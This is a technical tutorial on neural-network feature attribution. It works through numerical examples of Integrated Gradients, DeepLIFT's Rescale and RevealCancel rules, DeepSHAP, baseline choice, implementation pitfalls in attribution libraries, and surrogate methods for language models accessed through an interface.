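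Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) gives 50 to 300 points as the standard range. With too few points, the scores don't add up to the right total. On the small network, five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 give scores of (1.8, −0.6), which total 1.2 instead of 1. The size of this gap is a convenient check on whether there are enough points.

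### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT compares two forward passes, one for the input and one for the baseline. For every unit t in the network, it calculates the difference Δt = t − t⁰, where t⁰ is the unit's activation on the baseline. It then divides each difference among the units that caused it. The contributions must satisfy

Σ C(Δxi, Δt) = Δt

where C(Δxi, Δt) is the part of t's change that DeepLIFT attributes to xi. Shrikumar and colleagues call this rule summation-to-delta. It guarantees that the feature scores add up to the change in the network's output.

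To pass contributions back through several layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that produced it:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but it describes the whole change from the baseline, where a gradient describes a tiny change at one point. Multipliers also have a chain rule. If the features xi feed into units yj, and those feed into z, then

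m(Δxi, Δz) = Σj m(Δxi, Δyj) × m(Δyj, Δz)

A single backward pass can therefore calculate all the multipliers, and multiplying each feature's multiplier by its change Δxi gives its score.

The chain rule ensures that the features' contributions to z still add up to Δz. Multiplying both sides by Δxi and summing over the features gives their total contribution on the left. On the right, the features' contributions to each unit yj add up to Δyj, so the expression becomes the sum of Δyj × m(Δyj, Δz) over the units. This sum equals Δz because the units' contributions to z also add up to Δz.

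For a linear calculation y = b + Σ wi xi, the change in output is Δy = Σ wi Δxi, so DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution of wi Δxi and a multiplier equal to its weight. The bias b is the same in both passes and cancels out. Unlike gradient × input, DeepLIFT therefore attributes none of the change to the bias. Biases still affect the scores, because they determine where each ReLU switches on.

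### The Rescale rule

Non-linear functions need a rule of their own. For functions with a single input, such as ReLU and sigmoid, the whole change in the output must come from that input. The Rescale rule therefore sets

m(Δx, Δy) = Δy / Δx

This is the slope of the straight line joining the baseline and the actual value, and it can be non-zero even where the curve is flat. If Δx is almost zero, the division becomes unstable, so software uses the ordinary gradient instead.

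These are the numbers for the small network with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Quantity | At baseline | At input | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last ReLU's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The chain rule gives 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for x1 and 1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.5 for x2. Multiplying these by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives scores of 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

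In the saturated network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5, although its slope at (1, 1) is zero. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature has a multiplier of (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 and a score of 0.5. The rule also removes the jump in the single ReLU with a bias of −10. With a baseline of 0, the score at x = 10.01 is 0.01, the same as the output.

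Rescale and Integrated Gradients agree on the small network and the saturated network because the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line from baseline to input. The average slope is then exactly Δy/Δx. They can differ when one non-linear layer feeds into another. At (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1)

outputs 1. Rescale gives (0.5, 0.5), but Integrated Gradients gives about (0.67, 0.33). Rescale calculates an average slope for each ReLU and then multiplies the averages, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line and averages the products. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods converge when the changes from the baseline are small.

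Rescale is not equivalent to gradient × input in general, although Nielsen and colleagues describe it that way. On the small network, Rescale gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) and gradient × input gives (3, −1). The two methods agree for a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero baseline. Every activation is then zero on the baseline, so the multiplier of a ReLU with input z is ReLU(z)/z, which equals its slope. *Not Just a Black Box* notes that biases are often non-zero in practice.

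The requirement that scores add up to the change in output also affects which output to explain. Suppose a network adds two features and converts the total to a probability with a sigmoid. With both features at zero, the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) it is almost 1, and Rescale gives the features scores of 0.5 and 0. At (100, 100) it is still almost 1, and Rescale gives them 0.25 each. The first feature's score halves even though its value doubles, because the two scores must still add up to 0.5.

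Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the raw score before the sigmoid, for which the contributions are (50, 0) and (100, 100). For networks with several classes, they also subtract each feature's average contribution across the classes, because this average shifts every class's raw score equally and so doesn't affect the probabilities.

### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can still give misleading scores when positive and negative effects cancel inside a ReLU. Consider

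f(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The function x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) returns the smaller of its two features. It outputs 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference input, (0, 0). From the reference to (3, 1), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so DeepLIFT gives it a multiplier of 1. The direct effect of x1 is 3 and its effect through the ReLU is −3, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets all the credit. However, the output would be 0 if either feature were 0, so both are necessary.

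The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of the change in a ReLU's input. It measures the effect of each part twice, once before adding the other part and once after, and averages the two effects. For a non-linear function g whose input is z⁰ on the baseline and changes by Δz⁺ + Δz⁻, the positive part's effect is

Δy⁺ = ½ [g(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰)] + ½ [g(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

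and the formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the two parts exchanged. Each part has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δz⁺ or Δy⁻/Δz⁻. These effects are the Shapley values of the two parts.

For the minimum function, x1 raises the ReLU's input by 3 and x2 lowers it by 1. Adding x1's part first raises the ReLU's output by 3. Adding it second raises the output by 2, because the input then goes from −1 to 2, so the average effect is 2.5. Adding x2's part first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so the average effect is −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x1, so the attributions are 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x1 and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for x2.

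| Method | Small network at (3, 1) | Saturated network at (1, 1) | Minimum at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

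RevealCancel matches the Shapley values in all three examples, but in general it only approximates them. It treats all the positive inputs to a unit as a single group and divides their joint effect among them in proportion to their sizes. For ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, both DeepLIFT rules give about (0.67, 0.33). The network outputs 1 only when both features are on, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each.

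RevealCancel can also give credit to features that made no difference to the output. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −2, one feature adds 3 to its input and another subtracts 2. The input rises from −2 to −1, so the output stays at 0. Rescale gives both features a score of 0, but RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because the first feature would have switched the ReLU on by itself. Whether these scores are useful depends on the application. They are noise if the ReLU detects a pattern and its input merely fluctuates below the threshold.

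Shrikumar and colleagues saw both effects in a test on simulated DNA. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's outputs indicated whether both motifs were present. For sequences with both, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 site a total score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did. However, the scores were noisier with RevealCancel in every layer than with RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the two convolutional layers, which act as motif detectors.

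In their test on handwritten digits, they tried to shift the network's prediction from one digit to another by erasing up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, chosen using each method's scores. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the network's output most, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Analysts may therefore need different rules for different networks, or even for different layers of the same network. Their software may not offer the choice, since Captum's guide says it supports only Rescale. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes an R package, defines both rules.

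### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP as a way to take advantage of a network's structure when estimating Shapley values. Exact Shapley values for a whole network are too expensive, but many of its components are simple enough to solve individually. DeepSHAP calculates the Shapley values φi of each component's inputs and converts them into multipliers,

mi = φi / (xi − E[xi])

where E[xi] is the input's average value and serves as the baseline. It then combines the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule.

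For a linear layer, this gives the same multipliers as DeepLIFT. For an activation function with one input, it gives the Rescale rule, since that input gets credit for the whole change. The results differ for max pooling, in which a unit outputs the largest of several activations. Shrikumar and colleagues had left max pooling as an open problem, because using the gradient gives all the credit to the largest input.

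Lundberg and Lee illustrate the problem with three men who together win as many dollars as the highest score among them. The first answers 5 questions correctly, the second 4 and the third none, so they win $5. Using the gradient assigns all $5 to the first man. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two men could have won the first $4, but only the first could have won the last dollar. When 52 people were asked to divide the money, their answers were closer to the Shapley values than to the other methods' results. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for calculating these values takes a number of steps proportional to M² for M inputs, instead of M × 2^M.

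The 2017 proposal used a single average input as the baseline, but current software uses a set of baselines known as the background set. Captum's version runs DeepLIFT once for each baseline and averages the scores. According to the documentation for SHAP, the software library that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's paper, the scores add up to

f(x) − E[f(x′)]

where the average E is over the baselines x′ in the background set.

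For the small network at (3, 1), we can use (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the background set. The baseline (0, 0) gives scores of (1.5, −0.5). At (1, 1), the output is also 0 and the last ReLU's input is again −1, so that ReLU still has a multiplier of 0.5. But x1 changes by 2 and x2 doesn't change, so the scores are (1, 0). The average of the two sets of scores is (1.25, −0.25), which adds up to 1.

Using the average background input as a single baseline can give quite different results from averaging the scores over separate baselines. With (0, 0) and (4, 0) as the background set, the two sets of scores are (1.5, −0.5) and (−1, −1), and their average is (0.25, −0.75). Using the average input (2, 0) as the only baseline gives (1, −1). These scores add up to 0, because the network outputs 1 at both (2, 0) and (3, 1). But the network is not linear, and its average output over the two original baselines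 is 1.5, so the scores should add up to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee corrected this problem in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) and gave a theoretical justification for averaging over a background distribution. They also extended the method to stacks of different kinds of model, such as a neural network whose outputs feed into a set of decision trees. Each model needs a way to calculate Shapley values for its own inputs, and the chain rule combines these values.

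They also extended it to a model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Suppose the correct answer at (3, 1) is 3 and the loss is the squared error. The loss is (1 − 3)² = 4 at the input and (0 − 3)² = 9 at the baseline (0, 0). From the baseline to the input, the output rises by 1 and the loss falls by 5, so the loss's multiplier is −5. Multiplying the original scores by −5 gives −7.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2, which means x1 made the prediction more accurate and x2 made it less accurate.

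DeepSHAP avoids most of KernelSHAP's queries because it runs the network only on complete inputs and complete baselines, not on mixtures of the two, and uses the multipliers to estimate the effects of individual features. The computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines, so 100 baselines take about 100 times as much as one.

This shortcut is also the main source of error. According to Captum's guide, DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for a linearised version of the network. For the minimum function at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the only baseline, DeepSHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, but the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Adding more baselines reduces sampling error, but the scores for each baseline can still have this kind of error. DeepSHAP would get the Shapley values right if the network calculated the minimum with a max-pooling unit, so its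 scores depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes.

The second assumption is that features are independent. Using the same background set for every input gives the marginal approach, whereas Lundberg and Lee define their Shapley values with the conditional approach. Neighbouring pixels and letters of DNA usually depend on each other, so the two approaches can give different values. Dependence between features is not a problem for an analyst who wants marginal Shapley values, but the linearisation still is.

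### Choosing the background set

Changing the background set changes what the scores mean. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In the small network, x1 = 3 gets 1.5 when the baseline is (0, 0) and −1 when it is (4, 0). Both scores are correct, because 3 is high compared with 0 and low compared with 4. Likewise, the scores explaining a patient's predicted risk would differ between a background of healthy people and one of other patients.

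As with grey patches in LIME, a feature that already has its baseline value gets a score of zero, like x2 in the comparison with (1, 1). For images, *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common baselines. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero. This suits handwritten digits on a black background, where black is empty space, but in a photograph of a black cat it leaves the cat out of the explanation. A varied background set reduces the problem, because few pixels will match every baseline.

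An unrealistic baseline can distort DeepLIFT's scores even though the method never mixes the baseline with the input. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues' average-frequency baseline for simulated DNA gives every position 0.3 of an A, 0.2 of a C, 0.2 of a G and 0.3 of a T. A real sequence has exactly one letter at each position, so the network was never trained on anything like this baseline. The network's activations on it may be unusual, and DeepLIFT calculates every score as a difference from those activations.

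Randomly shuffled copies of the input sequence avoid this, since each copy is a possible DNA sequence. They contain the same letters as the original but usually break up its motifs, so the scores measure the effect of the letters' order. A dinucleotide shuffle also preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. But shuffling cannot reveal the effect of anything it preserves. If a network responds mainly to the proportion of G and C in a sequence, its outputs for the input and the shuffled copies will be similar, leaving little difference to explain.

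The background set also has to be large enough. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 samples for a good estimate and 1,000 for a very good one. The sampling error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Genomics software often uses fewer. According to its documentation, tangermeme's version of the method, *deep_lift_shap*, makes 20 dinucleotide shuffles of each sequence by default. If the same scaling applies, its sampling error is a little over twice what it would be with 100. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* shows how to fix the random seed so that the shuffles are the same every time, which makes the scores repeatable but not more accurate.

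DeepSHAP's scores can differ considerably from those of other methods on real data. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained networks to detect depression from 19-electrode recordings of electrical activity in the brains of 70 patients and 70 healthy people. Gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, largely agreed with methods that altered parts of the recording, while DeepSHAP's scores were distributed differently. The correct attribution for these recordings isn't known, so the disagreement does not show which method was wrong. The choice of baselines and DeepSHAP's linearisation could each explain some of it.

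## What each method needs to see of the network

Some analysts can only read a network's final labels, while others have all its parameters on their own computer. Each attribution method needs a minimum level of access:

| Access | What the analyst can get | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | The class the network chose | Rough versions of LIME and KernelSHAP |
| Probabilities or logits | A number for each class | LIME, KernelSHAP |
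| Input gradients | The slope of the output for each feature | Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients |
| All layers | Every activation, plus control over how the backward pass treats each operation | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP |

An analyst with only labels can still fit a surrogate by coding them as 0 and 1, but loses a lot of information. Suppose an interface returns 1 when the small network's output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the equally weighted surrogate's scores change from (1.5, −0.5) to (1, 0). The effect of x2 disappears because changing x2 from 0 to 1 never moves the output across the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the scores would be (0.5, −0.5).

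Rounding probabilities can also hide a feature's effect. A network with two classes turns a raw score of 8 into a probability of 0.9997 and a score of 10 into 0.99995. An interface that rounds to two decimal places returns 1.00 for both, so a surrogate fitted to its outputs can't show the effect of a feature that raises the score from 8 to 10.

Computing gradients requires a differentiable network and, for text, access to its first layer. A language model receives each word or part of a word as a whole-number code, and a slight increase in that code has no meaning. Analysts therefore take the gradient with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers that the first layer substitutes for each code, and combine the results into one score per word.

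The next table shows the number of passes needed to explain one output for one input. N is the number of altered inputs or feature combinations, K is the number of points on the line used by Integrated Gradients, and B is the number of baselines.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | N | 0 | Usually training data for tables, a replacement value for images |
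| KernelSHAP | N × B | 0 | B baselines |
| Saliency map | 1 | 1 | None |
| Integrated Gradients | K | K | One baseline |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | One baseline |
| DeepSHAP | 2B | B | B baselines |

With 1,000 feature combinations and 100 baselines, KernelSHAP needs 100,000 forward passes. With the same baselines, DeepSHAP needs 100 backward passes and 200 forward passes, two per baseline because software usually runs the input again alongside each one.

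Methods that only query the network become more competitive with gradient methods when the network has many outputs. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* explains that the compute they need depends on the number of alterations tested, while the compute gradient methods need depends on the number of outputs. Testing every single-letter change to a DNA sequence of 2,000 letters takes 6,000 forward passes, but each pass returns all the outputs. A gradient needs a separate backward pass for each output, so explaining 10,000 outputs takes 10,000 backward passes.

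Memory can also be a limit, since a backward pass uses activations that the software has to keep from the forward pass. DeepSHAP needs these activations for both the input and the baselines. tangermeme can process one baseline at a time and then average the results, so only two sequences are in memory at once. This gives the same scores as processing 20 baselines together.

### A rule for every operation

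Deep-learning software can differentiate every operation in a network that it has trained, so saliency maps and Integrated Gradients work without extra preparation. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP replace the derivative of each non-linear operation with a multiplier based on two sets of activations, so their software has to recognise each one and have a rule for it.

tangermeme keeps a list of these operations and treats anything not on the list as linear, which means that it passes back the ordinary gradient. If the last ReLU in the small network were missing from the list, its multiplier would be 1 instead of 0.5. The scores at (3, 1) would then be (3, −1). These add up to 2, but the output rises by only 1 from the baseline, so comparing the two totals exposes the mistake.

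The tutorial demonstrates this on Beluga, a network that predicts protein binding and other properties of DNA. With the correct rules, the gap between the two totals was below 0.001 for all 20 baselines. With the ordinary gradient in place of the ReLU rule, the gaps ranged from 1.8 to 12.1.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* describes a less obvious failure. It uses BPNet, a network that predicts how much a protein binds to a stretch of DNA and how the binding is distributed over 1,000 positions. To explain the distribution with a single set of scores, the analyst first has to combine the 1,000 outputs into one number. The code did this by multiplying each output by its softmax probability and adding up the results. This extra step was non-linear but wasn't on the list, and the gaps were between 0.66 and 1.40.

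Adding the whole step to the list caused an error because the standard rule requires an operation's input and output to be the same size. The solution was to split the step into a multiplication, which keeps all 1,000 numbers separate, and a sum, which is linear and needs no rule. The gaps then fell below 0.000001.

The incorrect scores had looked plausible. On a sequence containing AGATAAG, a strong binding site for the protein GATA2, both the incorrect and corrected scores highlighted the site, although the incorrect ones were too high. On a sequence with just the weaker site GATAA, only the incorrect scores highlighted it, even though the network's prediction showed little sign of binding there. An analyst who checked only whether the scores picked out a familiar motif would have missed the error.

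Captum produced the same incorrect scores without a warning. It calculates the gap only on request, and according to its *DeepLift* page, the result may not be valid if users supply their own function for the final scores. Genomics analysts often supply one because each position holds exactly one letter. In the BPNet test, Captum returned gaps of −2.3 to −3.8 even when the underlying calculation was correct.

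By contrast, SHAP runs the check by default, and tangermeme warns about large gaps. The tangermeme documentation suggests that a missing rule usually produces gaps above 0.01, while rounding errors are usually below 0.001. These thresholds only make sense relative to the size of the prediction, since even a gap of 0.00001 matters if the prediction is equally small.

The check tests only the total of the scores, so it can't show whether the individual scores are right. For the minimum function from the previous section, the Rescale rule gives scores of (0, 1) at the input (3, 1). These scores pass the check even though both features are necessary for the output.

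### Attention, normalisation, skip connections and reused layers

Support for newer kinds of network is incomplete. Captum handles a limited set of non-linear functions and can't access the sigmoid and tanh functions inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, so analysts have to rebuild those layers from separate parts. PyHealth, a library for healthcare models, has DeepLIFT rules only for functions that act on each number separately, and uses ordinary gradients for everything else.

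Falling back on gradients is a problem for attention, the operation that lets transformers combine information from different words or image patches. Attention multiplies each value by a weight, and both depend on the input. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 on the baseline to 0.8 on the input, while the value rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, an increase of 2.2. Multiplying each change by its gradient at the input attributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the weight and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the value, for a total of 3.4. A rule that averages over the two orders in which the weight and value can change attributes 1.2 and 1, which add up to the correct 2.2.

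Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Every output therefore depends on every input in the group, which a rule applied to each number separately can't represent. For the numbers 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the result is (1, −1). Raising the 3 to 5 changes the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 2, and the result is still (1, −1).

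The same difficulties arise with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related method that passes the output back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes rules that treat the attention weights, and the mean and standard deviation in layer normalisation, as constants. This makes the remaining calculation linear and preserves the totals, but the scores leave out part of what the network does. In the example above, with the mean and standard deviation fixed at 2 and 1, raising the 3 to 5 appears to raise the first output from 1 to 3. Similarly, when the attention weights are fixed, a word whose only role is to direct attention to another word gets no credit. AttnLRP also passes scores back through the calculation of the attention weights.

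The choice of rules affects results on real images. *Playing the Network Backward* measured how well a vision transformer's attributions concentrated on the object in the picture. The score was 0.711 with fixed attention weights and 0.624 with ordinary gradients through the attention layers. As with the wolf classifier, though, better localisation need not mean greater faithfulness.

Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Addition is linear, so it needs no special rule, but a feature can reach the output by two routes whose contributions may cancel. The minimum function, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), has this structure, and Rescale gives x1 a score of 0 because its two contributions cancel. Sarpong and Commey list addition, group normalisation, attention and concatenation among the cases where DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients may no longer agree, even for small changes from the baseline.

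Reusing a ReLU layer within a network can cause errors, because some programs store only one set of activations per layer and each use can overwrite the last. If all the ReLUs in the small network shared one stored multiplier, the final value of 0.5 would apply to them all. The scores would be (0.75, −0.25), which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The programs can also miss operations that the network's code calls directly, without defining a layer. Captum has rules for some of these operations, but they work only on data that contains the input and baseline together.

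None of this affects LIME or KernelSHAP, which run the network without changing how it calculates anything.

### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLIFT's access to the layers has another consequence: its scores can depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a second version of the small network,

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The original, f, subtracts 1 after applying a ReLU to x1, and g subtracts it before. The two networks always give the same output. If x1 is at least 1, ReLU(x1) − 1 and ReLU(x1 − 1) are equal. If x1 is below 1, the input to the last ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

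For g at (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The last ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The Rescale rule gives x1 a score of 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and x2 a score of 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
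| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Exact Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In both networks, part of the change has no effect because it only brings a ReLU to the point where it switches on. In f this happens at the last ReLU, after x1 and x2 have been combined, so Rescale halves both contributions. In g it happens at the first ReLU, which receives only x1, so Rescale reduces only x1's contribution. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so checking the sum doesn't distinguish them.

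A gradient doesn't have this problem, because the chain rule gives the slope of the whole function at a point, however the network divides up the calculation. A surrogate is also unaffected, because f and g return the same output for every query. With the same altered inputs, LIME would return identical scores for both. RevealCancel also gives f and g the same scores in this example, but it might not in others, because its grouping of inputs depends on the network's layers. Like Rescale, DeepSHAP depends on how the network divides up the calculation, and with (0, 0) as its only baseline, it gives the same two answers as Rescale.

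*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already argued that attributions should depend only on a network's function, and listed DeepLIFT, LRP and guided backpropagation among the methods that fail this requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also says that DeepLIFT and LRP fail, and that SHAP and SmoothGrad pass. Sarpong and Commey are inconsistent, listing Rescale as implementation-invariant in one table and only conditionally so in another. The example of f and g shows that Rescale is not implementation-invariant in general.

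One reply is that people sometimes want to know about the implementation. An engineer who plans to remove some units from a network needs to know which units it uses, and the network's outputs alone don't show this. *Playing the Network Backward* similarly distinguishes SHAP, which explains the effect of input features on a black box, from methods that trace how a network's internal parts produce its output. In its experiments, comparing the internal routes could distinguish trained networks from networks with randomised weights even when their pixel scores looked similar.

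This is a good argument for examining the layers, but a weaker one for input scores that vary with the layers. An engineer can't work out from the scores (2, −1) which ReLU switched on or where the network subtracted 1. Someone could also conclude from them that g depends more on x1 than f does, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

### Language models behind an interface

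Many companies offer their largest models only through an interface, so outside analysts have to rely on surrogates. For a language model, the surrogate's features are usually segments of the prompt, such as sentences or retrieved passages (documents added by a search system). The analyst removes random sets of segments and measures how the response changes.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this to the documents supplied with a question. It removes different sentences, measures how probable the model's original answer still is each time, and fits a sparse linear surrogate to the results with Lasso. A few dozen altered prompts can be enough when the answer depends on only a few sentences.

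The surrogate needs the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each calculated given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. ContextCite converts this to log-odds, log(0.36/0.64) ≈ −0.58. Log-odds suit a weighted sum better because they can take any value, while probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1.

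A linear surrogate can miss cases where passages are useful only together. For example, the question might ask where a film's director was born, with one passage naming the director and another giving the director's birthplace. As with the small network, adding products of features solves this.

With hundreds of segments, there are too many combinations to test each one. SPEX, from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), assumes that only a few combinations matter and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform, a technique for recovering the few large components of a signal from limited measurements. It can handle about 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of queries. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues published later that year, needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. It fits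 an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important combinations from the trees.

SPEX and ProxySPEX don't need gradients, but they need a number computed from the model's output for each altered prompt. For a classifier this can be a logit, and for generated text it is usually based on the probability of the original answer. An interface that returns probabilities only for text it has just generated may not provide that probability, because the model may answer an altered prompt differently. Short answers such as "yes" or "no" are easier, since the interface may list the probabilities of several alternatives for each token.

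If the interface returns only text, the analyst can run each altered prompt many times and count how often the original answer appears. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05. For 200 altered prompts, this takes 20,000 calls, and a long answer may never appear twice in the same words. Measuring how similar each new answer is to the original takes fewer calls, but the surrogate then explains the similarity score, which depends on how the analyst defines similarity.

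When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final answer also depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs and which the interface may hide. The provider may also add its own instructions, filter responses or update the model during the experiment. A surrogate fitted through an interface therefore describes the whole service, and the analyst may not be able to separate out the network's contribution.

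### Gradients of a copied model

An analyst who can't get a network's gradients can train a differentiable copy on its outputs and use the copy's gradients instead. Baehrens and colleagues did this in 2009 with a smooth approximation to a classifier. The analyst must query the network many times to train the copy, but not after that.

These gradients explain the copy, and they can be wrong about the original even when the outputs match closely. Suppose the original computes x1 + x2 and the copy computes

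h(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(1000(x1 − x2))

The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but at (1, 1) the copy's slopes are 11 and −9, while the original's are 1 and 1. Integrated Gradients also gives the copy scores of 11 and −9, because x1 and x2 are equal all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the copy's slopes don't change there. The errors cancel when the scores are added, so the total is 2 for both networks.

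The copy's Shapley values are about 1.008 and 0.992, compared with 1 and 1 for the original. A Shapley value is an average of differences between pairs of outputs. If each of the copy's outputs is within 0.01 of the original's, each difference is within 0.02, and so is the average. This holds only if the copy is accurate on the mixtures of input and baseline that the Shapley calculation uses, as well as on ordinary data. A trained copy is unlikely to have such rapid ripples, but matching outputs at a limited set of points does not rule out large errors in the slopes between them.

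Training data can also hide differences between the original network and its copy. If two columns of a table hold the same value in every training query, the original may use the first column and the copy the second. Their outputs will match on those queries, but the copy's gradients will attribute the output to the wrong column. Queries that change the columns separately reveal the difference, so an analyst should include some in the training data.

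A copy that matches the original network's output on every input may still give the wrong DeepLIFT scores. The original f and its copy g have identical saliency maps and Integrated Gradients scores, but DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. An analyst can't recover the original's DeepLIFT scores from its outputs without also knowing how it is built.

Owners have reasons to withhold gradients. Gradients make a network easier to copy. Finding all the coefficients and the constant of a linear model with 1,000 features takes 1,001 well-chosen queries if each returns only the output, but just one if it also returns the gradient. Gradients also show an attacker which small changes to an input would alter the prediction most. Finally, backward passes take extra time and memory.

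The owner could instead run the attribution method and return only the scores. DeepSHAP practically requires this, because it needs the model itself as well as the background data. Customers then have to trust that the owner used the right network and baselines, and the scores may still reveal some of what the owner wanted to protect. Withholding gradients isn't complete protection either, because anyone who can see precise outputs can estimate the gradients by comparing outputs for nearby inputs.

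## When a fitted surrogate and an averaged gradient agree

LIME fits a weighted sum to a network's outputs near an input, and SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients there. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME have the same expected scores if both use the same normally distributed noise. An analyst who can only query a network can therefore estimate its SmoothGrad scores, though this usually takes more samples than averaging gradients.

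Continuous LIME, or C-LIME, is a simplified version of LIME. It adds normal noise to every feature, runs the network on each altered input, and fits a weighted sum plus a constant by ordinary least squares. It has no on/off features or complexity penalty. It also has no distance weights, because the noise level σ already determines how far the samples spread. *GLIME* (2023) shows that ordinary LIME could also drop its weights if it drew its samples differently. For the small network, LIME's weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 have the same effect as keeping each feature with probability 2/3 and counting all samples equally.

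### Why the expected scores match

Let a be a random input drawn from a normal distribution centred on x, with covariance matrix Σ. The theorem states that

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where cov(a, f(a)) lists how strongly each feature varies together with the output. If the noise is independent and equally large for every feature, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just means dividing by σ².

For C-LIME, this is the standard formula for a least-squares fit. With one feature, the slope of the best line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a. For SmoothGrad, the result follows from Stein's lemma, a property of normal distributions:

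cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]

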